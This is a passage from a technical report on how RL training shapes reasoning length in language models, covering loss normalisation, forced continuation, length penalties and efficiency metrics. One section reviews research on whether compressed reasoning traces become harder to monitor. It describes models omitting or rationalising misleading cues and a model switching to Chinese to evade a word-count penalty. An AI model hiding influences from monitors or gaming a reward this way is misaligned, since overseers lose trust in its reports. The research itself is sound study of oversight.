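| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's rule finished ahead of DAPO's in three of the four cases. At the best point of each run, the two differed by at most about 1.3 points.

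Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker final results to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. If every token counts equally and wrong answers average 3,000 tokens while right ones average 1,000, the total push away from wrong answers is three times as large as the push toward right ones. Their balanced rule averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in that group. When the loss is divided by a constant, the imbalance is part of the correct gradient, but it can still make training less stable. *VL Norm* (2025) found that not dividing by length also makes the random variation in an answer's gradient grow in proportion to the answer's length.

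The better rule may also depend on the starting model. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that weighting all tokens equally worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, while averaging within each answer worked better on most datasets for the version that had already been trained further. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether a loss has a length bias.

### A loss that shortens answers

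Group sequence policy optimization, or GSPO, is a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. It uses one ratio per answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here π(*y*_i) is the probability of the whole answer under the updated policy, and π_old(*y*_i) is its probability when the model wrote it. The exponent adds a factor of 1/|*y*_i| to the gradient, so each token starts with a push of *A*_i/|*y*_i|, as in GRPO.

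Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that this term has only a slight effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They did not test this by changing GRPO's divisor. Even with equal contributions, the term can make wrong answers longer without changing average length, and the 2025 experiments found a clear difference in the length of wrong answers.

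They argue that clipping upsets the balance in GSPO, because all of an answer's tokens drop out of the update once its ratio passes the limit. Common settings let the ratio rise further than it can fall, so more wrong answers than right ones drop out. The remaining updates come mostly from right answers, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, with both losses and kept everything else the same. Its answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. This confirms that the choice of loss can reverse the change in length, though it doesn't show whether clipping is the reason.

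Their correction multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the divisor. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2,611 tokens per answer and scored 11.8% on AIME 2024 when trained with GSPO, compared with 3,940 tokens and 14.7% when trained with the correction. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correction raised length from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy from 76.7% to 83.6%. So removing a length bias can make answers longer as well as shorter. The extra tokens may have produced the gains, but the new loss also lets the model learn more from its long answers, which could have helped in other ways.

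Answer length also depended on the training questions. With GSPO, the image model's answers got shorter when it trained on a set of mostly visual questions, but longer when the set also included harder mathematics problems. A comparison of losses is therefore valid only if both runs use the same questions.

### Learning from wrong answers

Training on wrong answers can lengthen a model's output even if the loss is divided by a constant instead of by the answer's length. An update against a wrong answer lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the end marker, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) prove this for GRPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, but their argument doesn't depend on GRPO's division by length. The extra length may not be an artifact, because a model that continues past a wrong answer has some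 chance of correcting it.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers separately while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers grew slightly, while wrong ones first shrank and then grew substantially. With a simpler method that imitated only the model's right answers, both kinds stayed about the same length. Adding updates against wrong answers brought the growth back.

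Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length to the division by length. However, they tested this by removing wrong answers from training while keeping the divisor, so the growth could also have come from the pressure against stopping. The growth also wasn't clearly wasteful, since the model reached 65.9% accuracy when it trained on both right and wrong answers, compared with 53.6% when it trained on right answers alone.

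Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, come closer to separating the two effects. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, first with GRPO and then with the length bias removed. To see how much each model relied on long answers, we can look at how many points it lost when the researchers lowered the generation cap from 32,768 tokens to 8,192:

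| Training answers | Benchmark | Loss with GRPO | Loss with bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong | AIME 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Only right | AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Only wrong | AMC 2023 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Only right | AMC 2023 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The models that learned only from wrong answers lost more accuracy under the lower cap, even with the length bias removed, so the divisor seems to explain only a small part of the gap. The differences are small, though, and a drop in accuracy measures length only indirectly.

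### Do unsolved problems drive length?

Fatemi and colleagues argue that answers grow mainly because training includes problems the model cannot solve. They used PPO to train R1-Distill-1.5B on four olympiad problems it had never solved in many attempts, so every answer earned the same reward, −0.5. The answers still got longer, and the loss fell as they lengthened.

Their explanation rests on how PPO distributes the reward. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and the difference between the actual and predicted reward, *R*, determines the push on each token. This push fades by a factor λ, usually 0.95, with each step back from the end of the answer. Over a long answer, the factors add up to 1/(1 − λ), or 20. Leaving out an error term, the average loss for an answer of *T* tokens is proportional to

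$$L \propto -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

If *R* is −1, the loss is 0.02 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.002 for one of 10,000, so longer wrong answers have a lower loss.

But *T* appears in the formula only because the code averages over tokens. If the code summed over them, the loss would be about 20 at either length. The theorem therefore describes the flaw that Liu and colleagues had found in PPO codebases, and does not prove Fatemi and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning inherently favours long answers. The graph of falling loss is also weak evidence, because dividing by *T* lowers the loss of a longer answer regardless of why it is longer. The experiment does show that length can grow when no answer is right.

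Fatemi and colleagues also object to the earlier criticism of GRPO because a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. This is true of the loss value, but the update depends on the gradient, in which each token's share still shrinks as the answer gets longer.

Unsolved problems have a different effect in GRPO, because when every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four unsolved problems, only the penalty for departing from the reference model remained, and the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. So problems that DeepSeek-R1-Zero never solved could not have lengthened its answers in the way this theory describes. Problems it solved occasionally could have, since one right answer in a group of 16 gives the 15 wrong ones a negative advantage.

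When the model trained on problems it sometimes solves, its answers instead got shorter as accuracy improved. This happened with both PPO and GRPO, on three sets of four AIME problems that the model initially solved 16%, 25% and 37.5% of the time on average.

They then trained R1-Distill-1.5B with PPO on just eight problems from MATH. Across four benchmarks, the average length of its answers fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The whole gain came from science and engineering questions, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks, so the shorter reasoning may have lowered accuracy in mathematics.

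Even on this account, some of the growth in length is useful. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that failure first makes answers longer, that the extra text occasionally leads to a right answer, and that training then reinforces the longer reasoning that produced it.

### Is endless reasoning optimal?

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai and colleagues attribute redundant reasoning to the reward. They present a theorem that if the reward depends only on the final answer, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

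In this model, a problem requires *K* successful steps. At each point, the policy can attempt a step (which succeeds with probability *p*), write something idle, or stop. The reward is 1 if the policy has made at least *K* successful steps when it stops, and 0 otherwise.

The theorem is false as stated. Consider a policy that keeps trying to advance until it has *K* successes and then stops. It succeeds with probability 1, and its expected length, counting the stop, is

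$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{K}{p} + 1$$

With *K* = 5 and *p* = 0.5, that is 11 steps. This policy has a finite expected length, and it is optimal because no policy can earn a higher reward.

The model allows such a policy because each action can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the proof uses one. It starts with any policy of finite expected length and changes it so that, if it would have stopped before reaching *K* successes, it continues until it has *K*. This adds at most *K*/*p* steps on average, so the improved policy also has a finite expected length.

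The next part of the proof mistakenly assumes that if the original policy makes *M* attempts, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. That holds only if the decision to stop does not depend on the successes. Suppose *K* is 1 and the policy stops at its first success. If it made three attempts, the first two failed and the third succeeded. A binomial distribution with *p* = 0.5 would instead give a one-in-eight chance that all three failed.

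A narrower result still holds for a policy that can't tell whether its steps have worked. Any finite number of attempts *M* leaves at least a (1 − *p*)^*M* chance of failure, and another attempt always helps. But the benefit soon becomes tiny. With *K* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, an eleventh attempt raises the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. Real models also have some information about their progress, since the probes used for early exit can often detect that an answer has settled.

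Padding still neither raises nor lowers a reward for correctness alone, so other factors, such as the divisor, the training questions and the starting model, can determine the length. The PPO runs on eight problems more than halved the average length of R1-Distill-1.5B's answers with no length term in the reward, although Zhai and colleagues conclude that any remedy must make the reward depend on length.

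## Making the same model answer at different lengths

Retraining with a different loss can show why answers got longer, but anyone deciding how much reasoning to pay for needs to know how accurate the same model would be if it wrote more or less. The most direct experiment is to have one model answer the same questions at several lengths and plot accuracy against length. An experimenter can do this without any training by preventing the model from finishing, which is called forced continuation. The alternative is to train several copies of a model on the same questions for the same number of steps, each with a different length penalty.

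### Forced continuation

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *s1*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" and let the model continue. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after "Wait" and found three.

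On AIME 2024, forcing the model to keep reasoning raised its accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

The graph in *s1* shows accuracy climbing over a much wider range of lengths. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of that climb to the lower points on the curve, where the researchers had capped the reasoning. Wu capped four models, including two with no training on long reasoning traces, at a series of lengths, and accuracy rose with the cap for all four. This rise shows that some problems need more tokens than the cap allows, but not that a model would gain from continuing past the point where it normally stops.

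Wu then tested "Wait" on four other models, again with AIME 2024:

| Model | First answer | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers the second "Wait" left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-72B, was three more correct answers out of 90. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time, and R1-Distill-32B did so 55.6% of the time. Flat accuracy under forced continuation is therefore weak evidence that more reasoning would not help, because the model may not have reasoned any further.

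When answers did change, they sometimes changed back. In the published outputs of the *s1* model, a second "Wait" led the model to solve one problem it had missed after the first "Wait", but to miss another it had solved. Its overall score went up at the fourth "Wait" and down at the fifth, so a user without the answer key could not know when to stop adding them.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pushed the method much further with three R1-Distill models. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally reasoned for 385 tokens and got 82.2% of the questions right. The first few "Waits" raised its accuracy to 87.3%, at an average of 1,100 tokens, but by 15,980 tokens its accuracy had fallen to 70.3%. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

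The generation cap may explain part of the fall. The models could write up to about 32,000 tokens, and the traces averaged 15,980, so nearly half of them could have reached the limit. But when Ghosal and colleagues spent the same 16,000 tokens on several independent traces and took the most common answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10.1 points over normal reasoning instead of falling by 11.8, so the number of tokens alone did not cause the fall.

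### Training with a length penalty

Forced continuation keeps the model's parameters fixed, but it inserts a word at a point where the model would have stopped. A model trained with a length penalty writes all of its own text. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) used the reward

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(y) - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right)\right)$$

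Here *x* is the question and *y* is one of the model's answers to it. The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. The length of the answer in tokens is len(*y*), while mean(*x*) and std(*x*) are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to the same question. Comparing answers to the same question avoids penalising long traces just because their questions are hard. The logistic function σ converts this relative length into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. As long as α is below 1, even a very long right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

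Suppose α is 0.2 and the right answers to a question average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A right answer of 3,000 tokens then earns 0.946, one of 4,000 earns 0.9, and one of 5,000 earns 0.854.

Arora and Zanette trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B for 100 steps with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With α at 0.1, the 7B model's traces on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. With α at 0.2, its traces on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, reduced accuracy more. They suspect that length fell too quickly for the model to adapt. If so, a slower reduction might have reached the same length with a smaller loss of accuracy.

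Traces on MATH-500 and AIME also got shorter when α was 0. Experimenters should therefore compare each penalised model with the one trained at α = 0. If they compare it with the starting model instead, they will attribute to the penalty changes that training would have produced anyway.

GRPO's usual advantage calculation can cancel out the strength of this penalty, α. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, so their standard deviation is proportional to α. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which cancels α. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer has an advantage of √3, or about 1.7, whether α is 0.01 or 0.4. When Arora and Zanette tried dividing by the standard deviation, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left this step out of their main runs.

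### A peak at intermediate length

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes a wider sweep that covers R1-Distill-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers trained all three on mathematics problems, and also trained R1-Distill-1.5B on programming problems. They used the same number of training steps for every run with a given model and subject.

The researchers trained R1-Distill-1.5B on mathematics with five methods. Two had no length penalty; one divided the loss as GRPO does, and the other as DAPO does. The other three were Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP, which penalizes length more on questions the model usually gets right, and DRPO, which gives more weight to short correct answers. For the Qwen models and for programming, they used only DAPO's loss and ALP. They varied the strength of each penalty to get policies with different average response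 lengths.

The researchers also tried GFPO, which samples 16 answers to each question and trains on only the shortest eight. This made answers longer. They suspect that discarding the long answers also discarded the long wrong ones, so training didn't discourage them.

For R1-Distill-1.5B, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+. The contrast was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best policy trained with ALP scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

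The other results are less uniform. For Qwen3-1.7B, the peak was milder, and the policy without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised one. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. So the length that looks best for Qwen3-4B-Base depends on which year's competition the experimenter uses. The researchers point out that AIME 2025 was their hardest mathematics benchmark, so its peak may lie beyond the lengths they reached. Each competition also has only 30 problems.

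The 24.7% figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best of several ALP runs on the same benchmark. It would be fairer to choose the penalty strength on one set of problems and report accuracy on another.

### The most common answer and the average answer

To find out why accuracy fell at long lengths, the researchers sampled 16 or 64 answers to each question and grouped identical ones. They measured mode accuracy, the share of questions for which the most common answer is right. It often kept rising with length when the accuracy of individual answers did not.

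An invented example with ten samples per question shows how this can happen:

| Policy | Question A | Question B | Individual answers right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 10 right | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1 of 2 |
| Long | 4 right, 6 with different wrong answers | 7 right, 3 with different wrong answers | 11 of 20 (55%) | 2 of 2 |

On question A, the long policy is right no more often than the short one, but its wrong answers are no longer the same, so the right answer wins the vote. On question B, the long policy makes three new mistakes, which lower its average but are too few to change the most common answer. The short policy is therefore better for getting a single answer, and the long one is better when ten answers are put to a vote.

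The researchers measure the spread of answers by mode leakage, the average share of samples that differ from the most common answer:

$$\text{mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}(1 - p_q)$$

where *Q* is the set of questions and *p*_q is the share of samples that give the most common answer to question *q*. In the example, it is 20% for the short policy and 45% for the long one. On MATH-500, leakage rose steadily with length for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the other two models, it was high at short lengths, lowest near the best accuracy and high again at long lengths.

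They conclude that longer reasoning moves the centre of the answers toward the truth but scatters individual answers more widely. The rise in leakage supports the claim about scatter. The claim about the centre is less certain, because mode accuracy can also rise when wrong answers stop agreeing, as on question A. An experimenter could test this claim by taking the questions where the most common answer changed from wrong to right and checking whether the right answer had become more frequent.

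#### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues had already used the spread of answers to explain the rise and fall under forced continuation. They model both the answers and the reward as bell curves along a line. If *d* is the distance between the centres of the two curves and *S* is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2S}\right)$$

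This is greatest when *S* = *d*². If the model's answers cluster far from the right one, increasing the spread at first brings some of them closer to it, but increasing it further scatters them too widely. If the centre is already right, more spread only lowers the reward. Ghosal and colleagues infer that the early gains from "Wait" are illusory because they come from randomness instead of better reasoning.

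As evidence, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy. On MATH-500, the entropy of R1-Distill-1.5B's answers rose from 0.02 to 0.12 as its reasoning grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. At 16,109 tokens, entropy was 3.0 and accuracy was 78.3%, below the model's normal 83.2%.

These figures fit the idea that scatter lowers accuracy at long lengths, though the repeated interruptions could be affecting both entropy and accuracy. They are less convincing as evidence that scatter explains the early gains. The model started at 82.2% on GSM8K, so its usual answer was already right on most questions, and scatter can only lower accuracy on those. On the rest, randomly changing a wrong number will rarely produce the right one. It seems more likely that "Wait" led the model to find some of its mistakes, as it did with "raspberry".

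The account also keeps the centre of the answer distribution fixed while the spread grows. That may be reasonable for one model under forced continuation, but it does not fit separately trained policies, whose most common answers can differ.

### What else changes with the penalty

A length penalty changes what the model learns as well as how much it writes. The policies in a sweep start with the same parameters but diverge over hundreds of updates, and a short policy may use different methods from a long one. The curve shows how accurate a model can become when trained toward each length, but not what would happen if someone shortened the long policy's traces.

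A cap on generation length can lower accuracy at the longest lengths, both in training and in testing. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* used a training cap of 16,000 tokens in its sweep. Such a cap cuts off more attempts by a policy that writes at length, so that policy may learn less from hard problems. The limit in testing was 32,000 tokens, and only R1-Distill-1.5B was retested with double that limit. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 12,000 tokens, so more than a third of its answers could have reached the limit, and unfinished answers could account for some of its 5-point drop on AIME 2024.

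A training step also takes more compute when the answers are longer, so the short policies might have done badly only because they had processed fewer tokens. The researchers tested this by comparing the R1-Distill-1.5B policies again after 576 GPU-hours of training each. Policies with strong penalties had taken more steps than the others but still did worse, so a lack of compute does not explain the short policies' low accuracy.

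The best penalty strength differed between methods and models, so an experimenter can't copy it from another paper. Runs can also differ by chance. One ALP run became unstable and failed, but a second run with identical settings succeeded. Repeating at least the runs near the peak with new random seeds would show whether the peak's position is stable.

### Equal accuracy with fewer tokens

If a penalised model writes half as much and is just as accurate, it may have learned to do without text that it used to need, as in the multiplication example at the start of the report, where the solutions could improve as the checks disappeared. The missing half was therefore not necessarily padding, and deleting the same text from the old model's traces could still lower its accuracy.

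Training can also hide a loss in accuracy. In Arora and Zanette's runs, stronger length penalties cut the number of tokens by up to half while accuracy on the training problems stayed the same, but accuracy rose when the penalties were weaker. The models trained with stronger penalties therefore missed a gain they could have had with longer reasoning.

### What shorter traces disclose

Some text that has no effect on accuracy may still help a person or program reading the trace find out why the model answered as it did. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) reports that when the same models run at different levels of reasoning effort, such monitoring tends to work better as traces get longer. Training a model to write less might therefore make it harder to oversee.

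In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure. ThinkPrune cuts off answers at a fixed length during training. A group penalty compares each answer's length with that of other answers to the same question. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it, so a single trained model can answer at several lengths. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which, with the other two methods, made five settings for each model.

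#### Predicting the model's other answers

To measure faithfulness, they asked other language models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its trace for the original one. If *a*_no is the accuracy of these predictions without the trace and *a*_cot is their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

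If the trace raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, for example, it provides a quarter of the possible improvement.

This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. With L1, Olmo3-7B's traces became about 70% shorter and the gain fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% while the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter traces aren't necessarily less informative.

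Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. When predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo3-7B predicted it for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost no others. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes about half the time for prediabetic patients. It still named glucose as the main factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. In most settings where the gain fell, this kind of inconsistency accounted for over half of the loss, and no trace could have made up for it.

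#### Detecting outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading cues to the questions and had a DeepSeek model read the traces to detect when a cue had changed the answer. The model's score is its success rate on the changed answers multiplied by its success rate on the rest, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.25.

When the cue revealed what the user wanted to hear, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. When the cue was a sentence in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer, most models lost 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three lost more than 0.2, including Qwen3-4B, which fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

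The drop depended more on how much training had shortened the traces than on their final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

Some shortened traces left the cue out. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the detector classified 40% of Qwen3-8B's traces as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before training. Other traces mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming the model's own clinical argument. Qwen3-4B did this with the colleagues' opinion in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A test that only searched for a mention of the cue would count those traces as open about its influence.

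Earlier results that Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite also conflict. One study found that a length penalty made traces harder to monitor in toy tasks, while another found no consistent effect. The second study penalised word count, and its models learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words for a program to count.

The detector's score may fall after training because the model now leaves out the cue in particular, or only because shorter traces have less room for it. To find out which, an experimenter could delete random sentences from the original model's traces until they are as short as the penalised model's, then run the detector on both sets. If the detector does better on the randomly shortened traces, length alone cannot explain the fall.

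When compressed reasoning becomes harder to monitor, further training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that improved monitoring of one such model by rewarding traces for being informative about the model's own output.

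## Measuring accuracy per token

Training one model to reason at several lengths gives a curve of accuracy against length. Leaderboards and papers about training methods often reduce such results to a single efficiency score, and the choice of score can determine which model looks best.

### The simple ratio

The most obvious score divides accuracy by length:

$$\text{points per thousand tokens} = \frac{\text{accuracy in \%}}{\text{mean tokens per answer}/1000}$$

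Accuracy per token favours short answers, whether or not the model reasons. Suppose model A solves 60% of a benchmark with 2,000 tokens per answer, and model B solves 80% with 8,000. A scores 30 points per thousand tokens and B scores 10. A third model that guesses in 10 tokens and is right 20% of the time scores 2,000 points per thousand tokens.

Real evaluations show the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi et al., 2026) tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles about people whose attributes keep changing. Qwen3-1.7B solved 21% of the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75%, yet Qwen gave slightly more correct answers per thousand tokens. *ThermoQA* (2026) uses the inverse ratio on its hardest thermodynamics questions. Anthropic's Opus model used about 566 tokens per percentage point of accuracy and Google's Gemini about 29, but the ratio doesn't show that Opus was 6 points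 more accurate.

The ratio suits a situation with a limited token budget, an unlimited supply of questions and no penalty for wrong answers. With a million tokens, A would then produce 300 right answers and B only 100. But most users have a fixed set of questions and want as many right as possible.

Kaiser and colleagues make the ratio more informative by splitting it:

$$\frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{thousand tokens}} = \frac{1000 \times \text{share finished} \times \text{share of finished answers that are right}}{\text{mean tokens}}$$

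OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate on CogniLoad, but o4-mini gave 2.3 times as many correct answers per token. o4-mini finished 98% of its answers and got 78% of those right. Gemini finished only 77% within the token limit but got 97% of those right, so most of its failures were unfinished answers.

### Points gained per added token

A marginal measure counts only the improvement over a baseline:

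$$\text{marginal gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_B - \text{Acc}_A}{(T_B - T_A)/1000}$$

Here *T* is the mean number of tokens. Going from A to B gains 20 points for 6,000 more tokens, or 3.3 points per thousand.

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, compare models on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. Their 2026 leaderboard covers 37 combinations of model and reasoning effort, including five settings of GPT-5.5. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

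| GPT-5.5 effort | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Points per thousand tokens | Points per thousand added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 260 | 100.0 | – |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 46.8 | 36.5 |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 18.3 | 3.6 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The simple ratio of accuracy to tokens ranks the setting without reasoning first, even though that setting gets three out of four questions wrong. The marginal gain shows how quickly the benefit of extra tokens shrinks. The final increase in tokens added only three correct answers out of 200, which could be chance.

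A developer can inflate the marginal gain by choosing a poor baseline. If A padded its answers to 4,000 tokens, B's gain would rise from 3.3 to 5 points per thousand without any change in B.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, divide the gain by the ratio of the two token counts instead of their difference. B then scores 20/4 = 5, and padding A to 4,000 tokens would double B's score to 10. They treat a score above 1 as worthwhile but describe this threshold as a convention. Across seven benchmarks, reasoning had its highest average score on AIME 2025 and scored poorly on MMLU-Pro, where many questions depend on recalling facts.

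They also scored each increase in reasoning effort separately. Dividing the change in accuracy by that score gives the approximate growth in tokens:

| Model and benchmark | Change in effort | Change in accuracy | Tokens multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3.3 |
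| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA-Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | +2.4 | 1.6 |

Wani and colleagues suggest that overthinking may have contributed to the two declines. The larger decline amounts to about three of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, so it is weak evidence that maximum effort lowers accuracy.

### Accuracy within a fixed budget

Another approach sets a budget of *b* tokens and counts the right answers that fit:

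$$\text{Acc}(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbf{1}[T_i \le b]$$

*N* is the number of questions, *y*_i is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 otherwise, and *T*_i is its length in tokens. This measure favours models that are right within the budget and gives no credit for stopping early with a wrong answer. But a developer could pick the budget that suits its model best, so an evaluation should show the whole curve of accuracy against budget. It should also state whether the models were told the budget, because a model told it has 2,000 tokens may plan differently.

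*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) measures the area under such a curve for easy questions and combines it with accuracy on hard reasoning problems. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Claude Sonnet 4 without its thinking mode scored 97.4 on the easy questions and 32.1 on the hard problems, for a combined score of 48.3.

The easy part counts only thinking tokens. Models without a thinking mode produce none, so it doesn't penalize them for length, however long their answers are. A developer could exploit this by moving a model's reasoning from the thinking section into the answer.

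### The frontier of accuracy against length

We can also avoid a single score by plotting every model and keeping those that no other model beats on both measures. Model *j* dominates model *i* if

$$\text{Acc}_j \ge \text{Acc}_i \quad\text{and}\quad T_j \le T_i$$

with at least one of the two strict. The models that nothing dominates form the frontier. A and B are both on it, because B is more accurate and A is shorter.

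On the OckBench leaderboard, only eight of the 37 settings are on the frontier: all five GPT-5.5 settings, two GPT-5.4 settings, and Claude Opus 4.5. No model with downloadable weights is among them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 at medium effort (82.5% and 82.0%) but used 26 times as many tokens. Du and colleagues chose the questions on which models' response lengths varied most, so the gap in tokens is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

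A model can be on the frontier without being useful. GPT-5.5 without reasoning is on it with 26% accuracy because nothing else uses as few tokens, and the model that guesses in 10 tokens would be on it too. Developers who submit many settings also have more chances to get one onto the frontier by luck.

### Tokens up to the first correct answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, measure how much of a response comes before its first correct answer. Their outcome efficiency is

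$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,S}\frac{\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

where *T̂*_i is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer, and *S* is the set of responses that contain a correct answer anywhere. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview for 2 + 3, it wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first was right after 39 tokens, so the efficiency was 4.3%.

QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 42% and 52% on three sets of mathematics problems. The first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer.

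A model that gives one solution and stops has an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B therefore scored 75.4% on MATH-500, the same as its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 scored only 51.0% despite solving 96.4% of the problems. A model can also score well by padding its first solution, since only text after the correct answer counts as waste. A response that finds the correct answer and then abandons it still earns credit, because the final answer doesn't have to be right.

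The score also penalises useful checking. The invented model from the start of the report gets 900 solutions in 1,000 right, and its checks correct another 60. If the solution takes up 40% of each response, outcome efficiency is (900 × 0.4 + 60)/1,000, or 42%. Without the checks, the score would rise to 90%, even though the model would solve 60 fewer problems.

### Scores that combine accuracy and length

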